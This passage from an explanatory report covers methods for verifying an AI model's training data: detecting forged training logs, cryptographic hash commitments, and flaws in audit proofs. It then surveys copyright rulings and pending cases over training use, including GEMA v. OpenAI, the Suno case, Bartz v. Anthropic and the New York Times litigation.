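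Later researchers found the forgeries less convincing. Teodora Baluta and colleagues pointed out that repeating a calculation with the same hardware, software and random seeds should give exactly the same weights, so any difference reveals a forgery. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, considered this test too strict when the original hardware is no longer available. They measured how much honest recalculations differ on small models with up to 5.7 million weights.

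Forged steps could usually be detected by their larger errors. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest ones, or 100 times larger with the least precise number format. Replacing one record among many was harder to detect. Some of the errors were no larger than honest ones, but others were nearly 100,000 times larger. A forger has to replace the record every time it appears, so one bad match could expose the forgery.

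An honest company could also fail the check. In the researchers' example, a verifier finds that errors on its own graphics card never exceed 10^-8 and uses that as the limit. An honest company's log from a different card could contain errors of 10^-6, so the verifier would reject it. Suliman and colleagues still conclude that an informed verifier can detect existing forgeries if it has measured the normal errors properly.

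Full logs would also be enormous for large models. The final stage of OLMo 2 1B took 23,852 steps, and the institute saved the weights only every 1,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, saving a billion weights after each step would take about 48 terabytes, and models with hundreds of billions of weights would need hundreds of times as much. Spot checks would save work, but checking 300 of the 23,852 steps at random would find a single forged step only about 1.3% of the time.

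### Committing to the data in advance

Cryptography could prevent a company from later changing its account of what it trained on. The usual tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same code. Before training, a company could hash every document, combine the hashes in pairs until one is left, and publish it. This commits the company to its list of documents without revealing any of them.

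If an author later asks about an article, the company can prove that it is on the list by revealing a short chain of hashes linking it to the published hash. For 3.2 billion documents, the chain has about 32 links. If the list is sorted, the company can also prove that an article is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between.

This would settle only whether an exact file was on the list, and most disputes raise broader questions. An article with one changed comma has a different hash, and so does a paraphrase. A dishonest company could also commit to a clean list and train on other data. To rule that out, someone would have to repeat the training, or the company would have to supply a cryptographic proof that training on the committed data produced the model.

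Even a mathematically sound proof can fail if the steps happen in the wrong order. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes in which a company proves something about its model without revealing the model or the training data. Most either didn't specify when the company would see the audit questions or assumed its data or model could be trusted. A company that knows the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them. The remedy is to make the company commit to its data or model before it sees the questions.

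Commitments could therefore settle some future disputes if companies had to make them before training and an independent party could check the link between each commitment and the finished model. They can't help with models already trained without them.

### What courts have accepted

On 11 November 2025, Munich's regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine song lyrics, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's outputs and found that the model had memorised them, since they were too long and complex for the match to be chance. This is the same reasoning as the extraction bound, but the court didn't calculate a probability. However, the court started with lyrics that were in the training data, so it used the outputs to establish memorisation,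 not to prove training use.

The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only those nine lyrics and is not final. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

GEMA has since won a second case in the same court, against the music generator Suno. *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* (The Munich Eye, 31 July 2026) reports that the ruling covers six well-known German songs. The court heard some of the extraction research and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which contains a picture or song even though it stores it imperfectly. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), this contradicts an English ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

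The first judgments in the United States relied on evidence other than model outputs. In 2025, the courts in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta found that training on books can, within limits, be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judgments mention the authors' lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. But the authors in Bartz didn't need outputs to show that Anthropic had used their books. Ertan and colleagues note that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims over pirated copies.

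The New York Times case is one of about a dozen similar cases now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and he later accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He had not ruled by 11 November. The news publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

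OpenAI's brief of 23 October relies partly on its expert's finding that ChatGPT conversations very rarely contain word-for-word copies. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the brief's other arguments. OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse training with ChatGPT's separate web-browsing feature. It also says it used the public web archive Common Crawl, filtered out the publishers' websites with a blocklist, and did not fine-tune GPT-3 on a published collection of Times articles. A court can check such statements against the company's records, which are much better evidence of training use than any number of queries.

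Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI. They accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of concealing, over two years, that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content. If it had such tools, OpenAI could have searched its training data for the publishers' content, whose use in training outsiders have been trying to determine with statistics.

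To get a company's records, though, a publisher first needs a court to let its lawsuit proceed. A lower court had dismissed a lawsuit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story (2026), but a federal appeals court revived it on 4 December 2026. The site says it can now pursue its claim.
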